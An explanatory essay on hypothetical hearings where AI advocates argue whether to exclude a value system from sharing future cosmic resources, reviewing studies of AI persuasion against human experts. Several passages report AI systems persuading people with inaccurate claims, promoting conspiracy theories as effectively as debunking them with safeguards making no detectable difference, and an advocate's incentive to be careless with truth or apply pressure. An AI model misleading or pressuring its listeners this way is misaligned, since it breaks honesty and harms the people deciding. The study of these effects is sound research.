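# AI advocates and human adjudicators: what a gap in persuasive power means for deciding which value systems to exclude

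## What would an AI advocate do in a hearing over an excluded value system?

An AI advocate is an AI system that argues an assigned side of a dispute before the people who will decide it, whatever the system itself would conclude. Such a dispute could arise over the long-term future if humanity, with the help of advanced AI, comes to settle who will use the resources of space and for what. Some people might propose giving nothing to a certain value system (a view of what is worth bringing about) because they consider it abhorrent, and its holders might object. One way to settle the dispute would be a hearing in which one AI advocate argues for including the value system, another argues for excluding it, and a human adjudicator, sitting alone or on a panel, decides. No such hearing exists today, so any claim about how one would go is inferred from other evidence, such as experiments in which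 people judge arguments between AI systems.

### How rival value systems could share the future

People who disagree about morality can still make deals. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defined moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares above all about animal suffering, and her friend Paul eats meat and gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to his cause, and he agrees to give up meat. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind. Even two people who planned to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a fight over gun control can gain by sending the $2,000 to a charity they both support.

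Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill apply the idea to whole galaxies in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI. Suppose most people want a future that common sense would call a utopia, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and each side would get nearly everything it hoped for. Some deals would work without dividing up space. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could build one society whose members are both blissful and wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect some of today's obstacles to such deals to shrink, since superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable and AI delegates could spend plenty of time looking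 for bargains. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay, adds that the bargaining would mostly come before widespread settlement, so the parties would be trading claims to places nobody has reached.

The possible gains from a deal are large. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good, and other people's simulations hardly at all. If everyone acts alone, they each make simulations and get 1,000 units of value by their own values. If they all commit to making the shared good, they each get 1,000,000. Groups with other pairs of views have much less to gain. For example, two groups that both prize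 worship but serve different gods gain little from a deal, because no single activity serves both.

A strong faction may share because a compromise can be worth more to it than a fight, as Tomasik (2013) shows with an example in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild nature as it is, animal welfarists want to end the suffering in it even if that means losing most habitats, and the two race to control the first artificial general intelligence. Each has an even chance of getting everything, worth 100, or nothing, so each can expect 50. A deal that removes the 60% of suffering wild animals that the ecologists care least about, and keeps some copies of everything, might guarantee each side about 60. Shares in such a deal depend on power, so a faction gets roughly what it could expect from fighting, however others feel about its values.

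### Why some people would bar a value system

Ord says explicitly that these bargains are guaranteed to be good only by the standards of the people who make them. A trade may make the world worse by outsiders' standards, or on the correct moral view, if there is one. He thinks such harms are unlikely to outweigh the benefits overall, but a single trade can still be very bad.

The holders of System P, an invented value system, want to create minds in order to punish them. They might be willing to trade, and might ask only for a few remote galaxies. But the minds they mean to create are not party to the deal and cannot refuse it.

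A small share of resources could do great damage. Suppose the future is worth 1 if all resources go to good uses, a fraction *s* goes to the worst possible use instead, and each unit of bad counts *k* times as much as a unit of good. The total value is then (1 − *s*) − *ks*, which falls below zero once *s* exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). This formula reproduces MacAskill's figures for threats that someone carries out. With 1% of resources and equal weights, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the same 1% makes the value of the whole future negative. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bads weigh around 4 to 10 times as much. At 10, and assuming that System P's holders use their resources as badly as anyone could, a 1% share would lower the future's value by 11 percentage points, and a share of just over 9% would reduce it to zero.

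An excluded value system gets no share of future resources and no part in bargaining over them. The ban on bargaining is meant to prevent extortion. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe Alice, who is indifferent to animals and threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who cares about them, hands over resources. Holders of System P could do much the same by offering to create fewer victims in exchange for resources. Ord noticed a milder version of the problem, in which vegetarians pay people to give up meat and someone may start eating it in the hope of being paid to stop.

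There is a case against barring any faction. Tomasik urges compromise even with factions whose goals one fears, and a barred faction that is strong enough to fight has a reason to do so. Exclusion is therefore safest when used against weak factions, whose values are not necessarily abhorrent.

### Why a bar calls for a hearing

The adjudicators may be wrong. The holders of a second invented value system, System Q, harm no one, but they all want to remake themselves into something most people find repellent. A good hearing excludes P and admits Q. The adjudicators can fail by giving a share to a value system that really is abhorrent, like P (wrongful admission), or by refusing a share to one that is only unfamiliar, disliked or inconvenient, like Q (wrongful exclusion).

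Drug laws are something like a modern precedent for wrongful exclusion. MacAskill points out that most rich countries make it a crime to distribute MDMA and psychedelic drugs. The majority does not value these drugs highly, but a minority does, and they arguably do little social harm. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), reports an argument by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions. Most of these visions will be mistaken, but a few may be real advances, as the first calls to abolish slavery were. This tolerance has limits (Schwitzgebel excludes Nazis in his summary), and a hearing would have to determine what they are.

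An adjudicator cannot find them by relying on her own disgust. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if there is an objectively correct morality, it would probably strike most people as very weird. *How long is the long reflection?* (Torges 2026) likewise allows that moral truths discovered by AI systems "may seem alien or abhorrent to us at first". If P and Q both disgust her, she cannot use that reaction to tell which is which.

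The other worry is bad faith. Whoever controls advanced AI gains when a rival is excluded, because the rival's share goes back into the pool, so they could call a rival abhorrent without believing it. Moorhouse and MacAskill count concentrated power among the main obstacles to a good bargain. In November 2026, Torges warned in a second piece for Forethought that unconstrained control over sufficiently powerful AI could give one person or a small group a decisive advantage.

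People already make accusations about cosmic ambitions, and they may be sincere. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. In the Forethought example, total utilitarians are one party to a trade and end up with nearly all the galaxies. Both sides would want to be heard on whether the utilitarians' vision is closer to P or to Q.

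Either error may be irreversible. Tomasik thinks factions could most easily divide the reachable universe before anyone launches the first self-replicating probes. Afterwards, one round of consultation across the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would take about 110 million years, and inspectors who reached a distant region would have little protection from its owners. The iron-clad contracts that make trade safe would also protect a share that System P's holders should never have had. If adjudicators wrongly exclude Q, other parties will get the resources under equally firm contracts. The outcome might not be permanent, because Tomasik doubts that digital agents could keep their goals unchanged for billions of years, but a later correction would not help the minds that System P's holders had already punished.

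### Why the advocate would be an AI system

People who hold a despised value system make poor advocates for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that voicing highly unusual moral views risks condemnation, and a human lawyer who spoke for these people might face the same risk. Some interested parties cannot speak at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill credit much past progress against discrimination to groups who protested and went on strike for themselves, but chickens cannot do that, and people could design digital minds that never complain. In a hearing over System P, the future victims cannot speak for themselves, so the side arguing for exclusion needs a capable advocate as much as the challenged side does.

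Another reason to use an AI advocate is its ability. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human can and raise considerations that people might never have thought of. If the opponents of System Q had such an AI and the holders of System Q had only a human lawyer, few people would call the hearing fair.

The advocate for Q would explain what the members want, present evidence that they consent and that nobody else suffers, and answer objections. It might remind the adjudicator of practices that once disgusted people and no longer do. The advocate for P would have the same task but less favorable facts. It could argue that the created minds feel nothing, or that "punishment" is a hostile name for something those minds would endorse. It could also cite the same history of mistaken disgust, which might be entirely accurate.

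### Two gaps

The advocate-advocate gap is the difference in persuasive power between the two opposing advocates. The advocates are matched when this gap is zero. The advocate-adjudicator gap is the difference between the advocates' power to persuade and the adjudicator's power to check what they say. Matching the advocates does not increase the adjudicator's power to check.

Suppose P's advocate presents a long technical argument that the punished minds have no experiences. The opposing advocate, equally skilled, replies that one step, a technical claim in the theory of consciousness, fails. Q's advocate then presents a long technical argument that the remade members are still the people who consented, and the opponent again replies that one step fails. Only the first objection is correct. An adjudicator who can follow neither step cannot tell this from hearing the arguments.

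In the extreme case, the adjudicator cannot tell the two hearings apart. Whatever rule she follows, she admits P and Q with the same probability, *p*. The chance that she wrongly admits P is *p* and the chance that she wrongly excludes Q is 1 − *p*, so the two always add up to 1. If she becomes more cautious, she protects P's victims better but is more likely to wrong Q's members, and the total stays at 1. She can reduce it only if she can tell the cases apart, either because she checks better or because the side that is right is easier to argue.

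Torges expects people to defer routinely to AI systems on questions of fact, because accurate systems will keep proving right. On questions of value, he thinks deferring does not remove the decision, since a person must still choose which system to defer to. An adjudicator who wanted to defer in a hearing would clearly face this problem, because the two AI advocates are assigned to disagree.

The gap between the advocates would matter even if the adjudicator could check every claim she heard, because the weaker advocate might never make a decisive one.

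### Reasons and pressure

An advocate can change an adjudicator's mind with good reasons, misleading reasons or pressure. Good reasons bear on whether the value system is abhorrent and hold up when checked. Misleading reasons appear to bear on it but are false, selective or badly argued. Pressure sways the adjudicator without bearing on the question, for example through flattery, fatigue or a hint that her colleagues have already made up their minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a rougher distinction. They observe that decision procedures differ in how far they produce decisions based on "good reasons versus other things", and give voting to signal allegiance to a social group as an example of the latter.

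Advocates on either side can use fair or unfair means of persuasion. Q's advocate gives the adjudicator a good reason when it proves that the members consent. It misleads her when it shows her only the happiest members, even though Q deserves to win, and it pressures her when it tells her that later generations will despise her for refusing. A correct verdict therefore does not prove that the persuasion was fair. An AI system's measured ability to change minds does not by itself show which means it used, and some ideas may catch on whatever their merit. Torges says people will have to learn to discern whether an influence serves or undermines them. He has in mind AI mentors and friends, whom a person can come to know over years, whereas an adjudicator would probably have much less time.

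This raises the questions of whether matched advocates are enough to make such a hearing fair, and whether an advocate far more persuasive than its human adjudicators could win admission for a value system like P. Both answers depend on how much more persuasive the advocates are likely to be than the adjudicators. The closest evidence comes from experiments that compare AI systems with human persuaders.

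## How much more persuasive than people are AI systems?

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough comparison so far, four experiments in which AI systems and people competed to change strangers' minds. The researchers analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 paid volunteers. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They preregistered all four experiments, filing their plans before collecting any data. They released the results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey from that September.

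### AI systems against human experts

The first three experiments were about ten British policy proposals, such as keeping the monarchy, allowing more immigrants and legalising physician-assisted suicide. Each volunteer rated their agreement with one proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner for about 14 minutes, then rated the proposal again. The partner was a human persuader, an AI persuader or, in the control group, an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. Volunteers were not told whether their partner was human. A persuader's effect is the rise in agreement among the people it talked to minus the rise in the control group, in percentage points (pp).

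The AI systems faced four kinds of people, and one of the four came back for a second attempt.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
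| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 laypeople who had competed over three weeks. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and each had held thousands of such conversations. Every elite debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best. The top performers in each of these groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

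The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, moved listeners by about 13 pp on average. Elite debaters had nearly two thirds of that effect, and random laypeople a little over a third. Even the most persuasive person seems to have fallen short of the AI average. Among the 275 people who took part in the first two experiments, the highest estimated effect was 9.9 pp, achieved by a coached debater, compared with an AI average of 13.9 pp in those experiments. The AI systems also led on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 pp.

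AI's lead over people was 8.7 percentage points among listeners whose initial agreement was fairly low (at the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those whose initial agreement was fairly high (at the 75th). An adjudicator who starts out loathing System P would be at the low end. Part of the difference may arise because people who already agree have less room to move up.

Coaching raised the debaters' effect by only 1.0 pp, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +2.5), although they wrote longer messages with more facts afterward. The coaching tool let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Within each experiment, AI's lead over them went from 6.0 pp before coaching to 4.1 pp after. The 4.6 pp in the table is lower than 6.0 because it pools the AI results from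 all three experiments.

The fourth experiment measured donations to charity. The team recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each volunteer talked with one of these canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6 or with the neutral control, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.4 pence and the AI raised it by 17.2 pence.

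Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as nearly three times as effective. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for Forethought, calls that a substantial overstatement, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalise to real donations. The ratio is also uncertain because the confidence interval for the canvassers runs from 0.0 to 12.8 pence, so their true effect could be close to zero or close to the AI's. The direct difference between the two, 10.8 pence, is more certain (confidence interval 6.4 to 15.1).

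The researchers had told the AI to use only one technique, giving facts about what a donation achieves. Volunteers nevertheless rated it above the canvassers on all seven techniques in the questionnaire, including stirring emotion and making people anticipate regret. Some of these would count as pressure in a hearing. But the ratings are weak evidence that the AI used these techniques, because people who enjoyed a conversation may rate everything about it higher.

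### Smaller leads in other studies

Other comparisons have mostly used older models and found a smaller advantage for AI. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran short debates with 900 participants in the United States. Each participant debated either another participant or GPT-4, arguing an assigned side of a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. In some debates, the opponent received personal data about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

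With those data, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would agree more with the opposing side by 81%, compared with an ordinary human opponent. Without the data, its lead was unclear (+22%, with an interval from −16% to +77%). Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without, but they withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error (the corrected P value is 0.07). Unlike an adjudicator, their participants also had a side to defend.

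*This House Debates AI* is closer to a hearing in that outside raters judged the exchanges. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, faced 20 experienced debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates and won 51.2% of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies in which AI systems and people were about equally persuasive on average. The results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

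Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, gave 835 people short texts on political questions and found that GPT-4's arguments moved readers no more than neutral text did. So an advocate that only files a written brief may be weaker than one that also answers the adjudicator's questions. In the same experiment, a much smaller model became more persuasive after further training on examples of persuasive argument, so tests of off-the-shelf models may understate what a purpose-built advocate could do.

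A separate team also found that recent chatbots are strong persuaders, though the human standard was easier to beat. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four chatbots with a real campaign video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. The video raised support by 13.5 pp, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 pp. But the video lasted a minute at most and a typical chatbot conversation ran to seven turns, so some of the gap may come from the extra exposure.

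The differences between chatbots may be more relevant to a hearing. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 22.4 percentage points on this issue and Grok 4 gained 18.8, so two sides using different models could easily start out unequal in persuasive power.

### Where the lead comes from

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive mainly because it supplies more information. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. Longer replies hold more facts, and the AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Listeners changed their views more when they met more claims. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect.

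That is only a correlation, so the team also tested AI persuaders slowed to a debater's pace, with replies of about 51 words after a wait of about 92 seconds. These slowed systems made about 12 claims per conversation. Their effect was 4.2 pp smaller than that of the unrestricted AI, and the lead over coached debaters disappeared (0.0 pp, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6). Listeners also rated the slowed AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned less by a similar margin. Their sense of being understood fell only about half as much. We would expect this pattern if the AI persuaded mainly through facts, and it suggests slowing AI advocates as one possible remedy for a hearing.

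The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, so coached debaters made only four or five. They still tied with a slowed AI that made about 12, so each of their claims seems to have been more persuasive. The test also changed length and waiting time together, so it can't show which of the two mattered.

Evidence from other teams on the volume explanation is mixed. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) halved the length of an AI's replies about conspiracy theories without making them detectably less persuasive, although the shorter conversations still contained about 18 factual claims. When Chen and colleagues told chatbots to concentrate on information, some became slightly more persuasive, but GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. But Salvi and colleagues limited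 GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage of the debate, and without personal data it did not clearly beat people, as the volume explanation would predict.

If volume is the main cause, neither of two AI advocates would gain an edge over the other from it, because both could write 294 words in a second. The adjudicator would still read at human speed and would have to keep up with both.

### Could listeners tell which claims were true?

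All of this would be fairly reassuring if the facts were accurate, because an adjudicator who changes her mind after hearing more relevant facts has good reasons to. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract the claims from each conversation and check them by searching the web. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

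The accuracy of the claims was almost unrelated to how listeners judged them, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This may be the study's most worrying result for a hearing, because the advocate-adjudicator gap depends on how well the adjudicator checks claims, and these listeners hardly checked at all. AI's lead over debaters compares one persuader with another, so it resembles the advocate-advocate gap that would open if one side had an AI system and the other a human lawyer.

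An advocate whose only goal is to win might also have a reason to be careless with the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues took the fact-heavy instructions for their AI persuaders from an earlier study in *Science*. The most persuasive AI arguments in that earlier study tended to be the least accurate, according to the London School of Economics news release *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025).

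Knowledge gave listeners some protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was about a quarter smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 percentage points) than among those who knew less (7.0). An expert adjudicator might do better still, but the volunteers knew about ordinary British politics, and few people know as much about the inner lives of minds that do not exist yet.

The volunteers had little chance to check anything, because 37 claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds. An adjudicator who spent five minutes on each claim would need about three hours to verify a conversation of that length. She could take that time, whereas the volunteers had no reason to. But although she could look up what a benefit costs, a web search could not settle whether one of System P's victims would feel pain.

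### How long the effects lasted

In September 2026 the team invited the volunteers back, typically 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations. The effect of the AI persuaders had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp. In the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any effect when they offered a new £1 bonus. They had not preregistered this follow-up, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main results, but such a steep decline is unlikely to be an artifact of how they analyzed the data.

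The fading of persuasive effects is less reassuring when the adjudicator has to decide soon after hearing the arguments. A voter who hears an argument in spring may have drifted back to her old view by an autumn election, but an adjudicator who rules at the end of a hearing would do so while the effect was near its peak. If her ruling allocates galaxies under unbreakable contracts, it will remain in force even after her conviction fades.

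### How an adjudicator differs from a paid volunteer

The volunteers earned about £12 an hour to give their opinions, and nothing depended on their answers. Each sat alone and heard one persuader, with nobody to point out an error or a missing fact. An adjudicator would have a duty to decide well, more time and perhaps colleagues to consult. Most importantly, she would also hear an opposing advocate. Each of these would probably make her harder to persuade than a volunteer, but the experiments tested none of them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that their results may not carry over to face-to-face settings such as courtrooms, where rapport and a speaker's standing may matter more.

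Some differences could make an adjudicator more vulnerable to persuasion than the volunteers were. The volunteers already had views about the monarchy and immigration, while an adjudicator might have only her disgust to set against an unfamiliar argument about consciousness. A hearing could also last for weeks, which would give an advocate time to learn what persuades her. The last conversations took place in May 2026, so the figures do not cover any model released since then, let alone the systems that might exist when people divide up the universe.

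Sceptics of AI persuasion often point to the world outside the laboratory, where Tadepalli finds no evidence that AI is having such effects. Linch gives this more weight than the experiments and places AI, across all forms of social influence, somewhere between the median person and the median professional. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view she already holds is harder still. These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots will soon decide elections. They are less reassuring about a hearing, where the adjudicator has to pay attention, although the advocate would still struggle to change any settled view she already held.

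Even so, the measured lead over experts is only a few points on a 100-point scale. Suppose an adjudicator rates her agreement with admitting a value system from 0 to 100 and admits it if she ends above 50. If she starts at 10 and moves by the average amounts in the first three experiments, an elite debater would bring her to about 18 and an AI system to about 23, and she would vote to exclude either way. If she starts at 40, the debater would bring her to about 48 and the AI to about 53, so only the AI would change her vote. Real people vary around these averages, and some who start at 10 would move much further. But on an otherwise evenly split panel, an AI could get System P admitted by persuading one adjudicator who started at 40.

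## Do beliefs changed by AI last, and does the truth have an advantage?

The AI systems' effect on people's views of British policies had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues asked them again 5 to 10 months later. Some factual beliefs seem to stay changed for longer. The main evidence comes from research on belief in conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had thought it almost impossible to argue people out of these beliefs, on the theory that believers want them to be true.

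### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested that view on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described a theory in their own words and gave the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with the model for three rounds, or about eight minutes. In the treatment group, the model tried to rebut the participant's own evidence. In the control group, it discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

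Belief fell by about 20% in the treatment group and by 1 to 3% in the control group. The difference between the groups was 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second. The researchers surveyed participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months, and found no detectable change since the conversation. The people who skipped a follow-up survey may be the ones who returned to their original belief, but even if all of them had, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

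The change also spread to theories that had not come up in the conversation. Average belief in 15 popular conspiracy theories fell by 3.1 points and was still 2.5 points below its starting level two months later.

Most believers remained believers, however. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treatment group ended below 50 on the scale, so nearly three quarters still thought their theory at least as likely to be true as false. *Just the Facts*, by the same three researchers, looked only at people who had started above 50. Of these, 16.5% ended below 50 after talking to GPT-4, and 23.1% did after talking to the newer GPT-5.2. AI reversed attitudes to policy more often. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of the volunteers who opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system. Many of them probably started closer to the middle than convinced conspiracy theorists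 do.

### Why some changes last longer than others

A plausible explanation is that some beliefs rest on claims that anyone can check. Suppose a woman thinks the Moon landings were faked because the American flag stands out as if in a wind. An AI tells her that the flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge. Once she knows about the rod, the flag stops being evidence of a hoax, and that will still be true months later. Her view on whether Britain should admit more immigrants depends instead on how she weighs wages, rents, fairness and sympathy for strangers. A conversation can make her think more about one side's considerations for an afternoon, but later she hears the other side's from the news and her friends.

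Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and some results fit it badly. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) studied 375 people who believed a myth about psychology, such as the easily checked claim that we use only 10% of our brains. About a third of them talked to an AI that tried to correct the myth, while the rest read a textbook-style passage or chatted about something unrelated.

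In the AI group, average confidence in the myth fell from 91 to 52, then rose to 57 after two months. The textbook group ended at 66, and by then the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

The gap between the group the AI had corrected and the control group, who had only chatted, shrank from 33 points to 18. Relapse explains only part of this change. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found that the corrected group rebounded by 6.0 points, while the control group drifted down by 9.8 without being corrected. How much each group contributed is uncertain because a fifth of the control group had dropped out.

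Some changes that don't rest on a checkable claim have also lasted for a while. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a 400-person experiment in which talking to an AI increased intellectual humility, a disposition rather than a factual belief. The gain was the same after 14 days as on the first day. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that shifts in moral judgments were also still present at a follow-up about two weeks later.

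| What the AI changed | Effect at first | Effect at the last follow-up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 16.8 points | No detectable decline after 2 months | Costello, Pennycook and Rand |
| Belief in a psychology myth | 33 points | 18 points after 2 months | Corbett and Tangen |
| Attitude to a British policy | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months | Hackenburg and colleagues |
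| Intellectual humility | 0.19 scale points | 0.19 scale points after 14 days | *General Intellectual Humility* |

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the follow-up periods differed. Changes in policy attitudes had at least three months longer to fade than changes in conspiracy beliefs, and the policy changes might have looked fairly durable if measured after two weeks.

A verdict on a value system would probably mix beliefs about facts with attitudes to policy. Whether the members of System Q consent to being remade is a question of fact, and an adjudicator who has seen good evidence of their consent would probably still believe it a year later. Whether she should tolerate something that repels her is more like a question of policy. The case for System P depends on the factual claim that its victims feel nothing. Because nobody can check that claim directly, nobody can conclusively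 refute it, and her belief in it might drift as an attitude to policy does.

### Does it help to know that the AI is partisan?

In a hearing, everyone would know that each advocate was arguing an assigned side. The participants in the original conspiracy experiments thought they were talking to a neutral AI, so perhaps they deferred to it because it seemed impartial. If so, an adjudicator who knew that the advocate had been assigned its side would be much harder to persuade.

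Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade them does not seem to make people much harder to persuade. *Just the Facts* warned one group that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to another group as a debate. Belief fell by 9.1 points in the first group and 11.9 in the second, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. These groups were small, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so a warning may still help a little. Taking away the AI's facts made a much clearer difference. When it was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used stories and emotional appeals, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

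Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants they were talking to an expert, without mentioning AI. In comments afterwards, 45% of that group clearly described the expert as human, and 21% suspected an AI. The conversations worked about equally well whichever description people received. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, went further and concluded that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI.

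Suspecting an AI of bias does seem to matter. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people led to see an AI as politically biased rated it as less persuasive and trusted chatbots less afterwards. An adjudicator might react the same way to an advocate she saw as hostile to her side. But she would know that both advocates were partisan, and distrusting both equally would not tell her which one was right.

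### Persuading people of false theories

In all of these experiments the AI had the better case. A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from the original conversations and rated 127 true. Costello, Pennycook and Rand left open whether an AI would persuade equally well for a falsehood. Their only hint came from the 1.2% of participants who had named a true theory, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. The AI did not detectably lower belief in those theories, but the estimate was extremely imprecise because so few people had named one.

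*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on this question with 2,724 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue for or against the theory. Most such theories are poorly supported, but a few may be true, so arguing for one only approximates arguing for a falsehood.

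| GPT-4o's set-up | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard version | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard version, told to use only accurate claims | +4.8 points | −11.2 points |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at spreading belief as at reducing it, and the standard safeguards made no detectable difference. Participants also preferred the AI that promoted the theory. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8), said it gave them more new information, and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more. The researchers suggest that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so an AI arguing against one had to contradict them. An adjudicator already disgusted by System P might therefore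 warm to the advocate for exclusion, but she would react the same way in the hearing over System Q, where the advocate for exclusion is wrong.

One result does suggest that the truth has an advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it. An adjudicator who starts at 10 on a 100-point scale and admits a value system only above 50 would have to move more than 40 points to admit System P. Shifts that large may be rarer when the case is bad. But participants in this experiment started out undecided, so the 8% is weak evidence about somebody who starts with a firm view.

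### What a listener already knows

Truth seems to have a greater advantage when listeners know something about the subject. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people questions about physics, probability and logic, then had them discuss some of their answers with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. In the first experiment, the last question was one the participant had felt unsure about, and the AI won people over 82% of the time when its answer was wrong and 76% of the time when it was right, a difference that could be chance. On the opening question, which participants had answered confidently, the AI succeeded 84% of the time with right answers and 57% of the time with wrong ones across the first two experiments.

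That advantage disappeared in a later experiment when the AI stated an answer without arguing for it. People apparently noticed problems with a false claim only when they heard arguments for it that they could compare with what they knew. In the fourth experiment, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with the truth and 33% with falsehoods, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The gap between truth and falsehood looks narrower for GPT-5, but the experiment was too small to establish that.

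An adjudicator at a hearing over System P would probably be more like the unsure participants, even if her disgust made her feel certain. Even well-founded confidence offers limited protection. In the third experiment, the AI talked participants out of a correct answer in 42% of conversations, though they had felt about 95% sure of it.

An adjudicator could try to judge the advocates by their record. Jones and colleagues found that this works only if somebody reveals the right answers. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row talked 21% of them out of a correct answer, compared with 67% for an AI that had been right four times. Without that feedback, the figures were 48% for the AI with the bad record and 38% for the one with the good record, a difference that could be chance. Adjudicators would not get that feedback,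 because nobody could show them whether the last value system they admitted was abhorrent.

### Correcting a false belief

The opposing advocate could try to undo the effect of false claims. After GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants that it had misled them and gave them a second conversation, in which an AI rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, the second conversation lowered belief in the conspiracy theory by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below its level before either conversation. With the standard model, belief fell by 14.6 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level.

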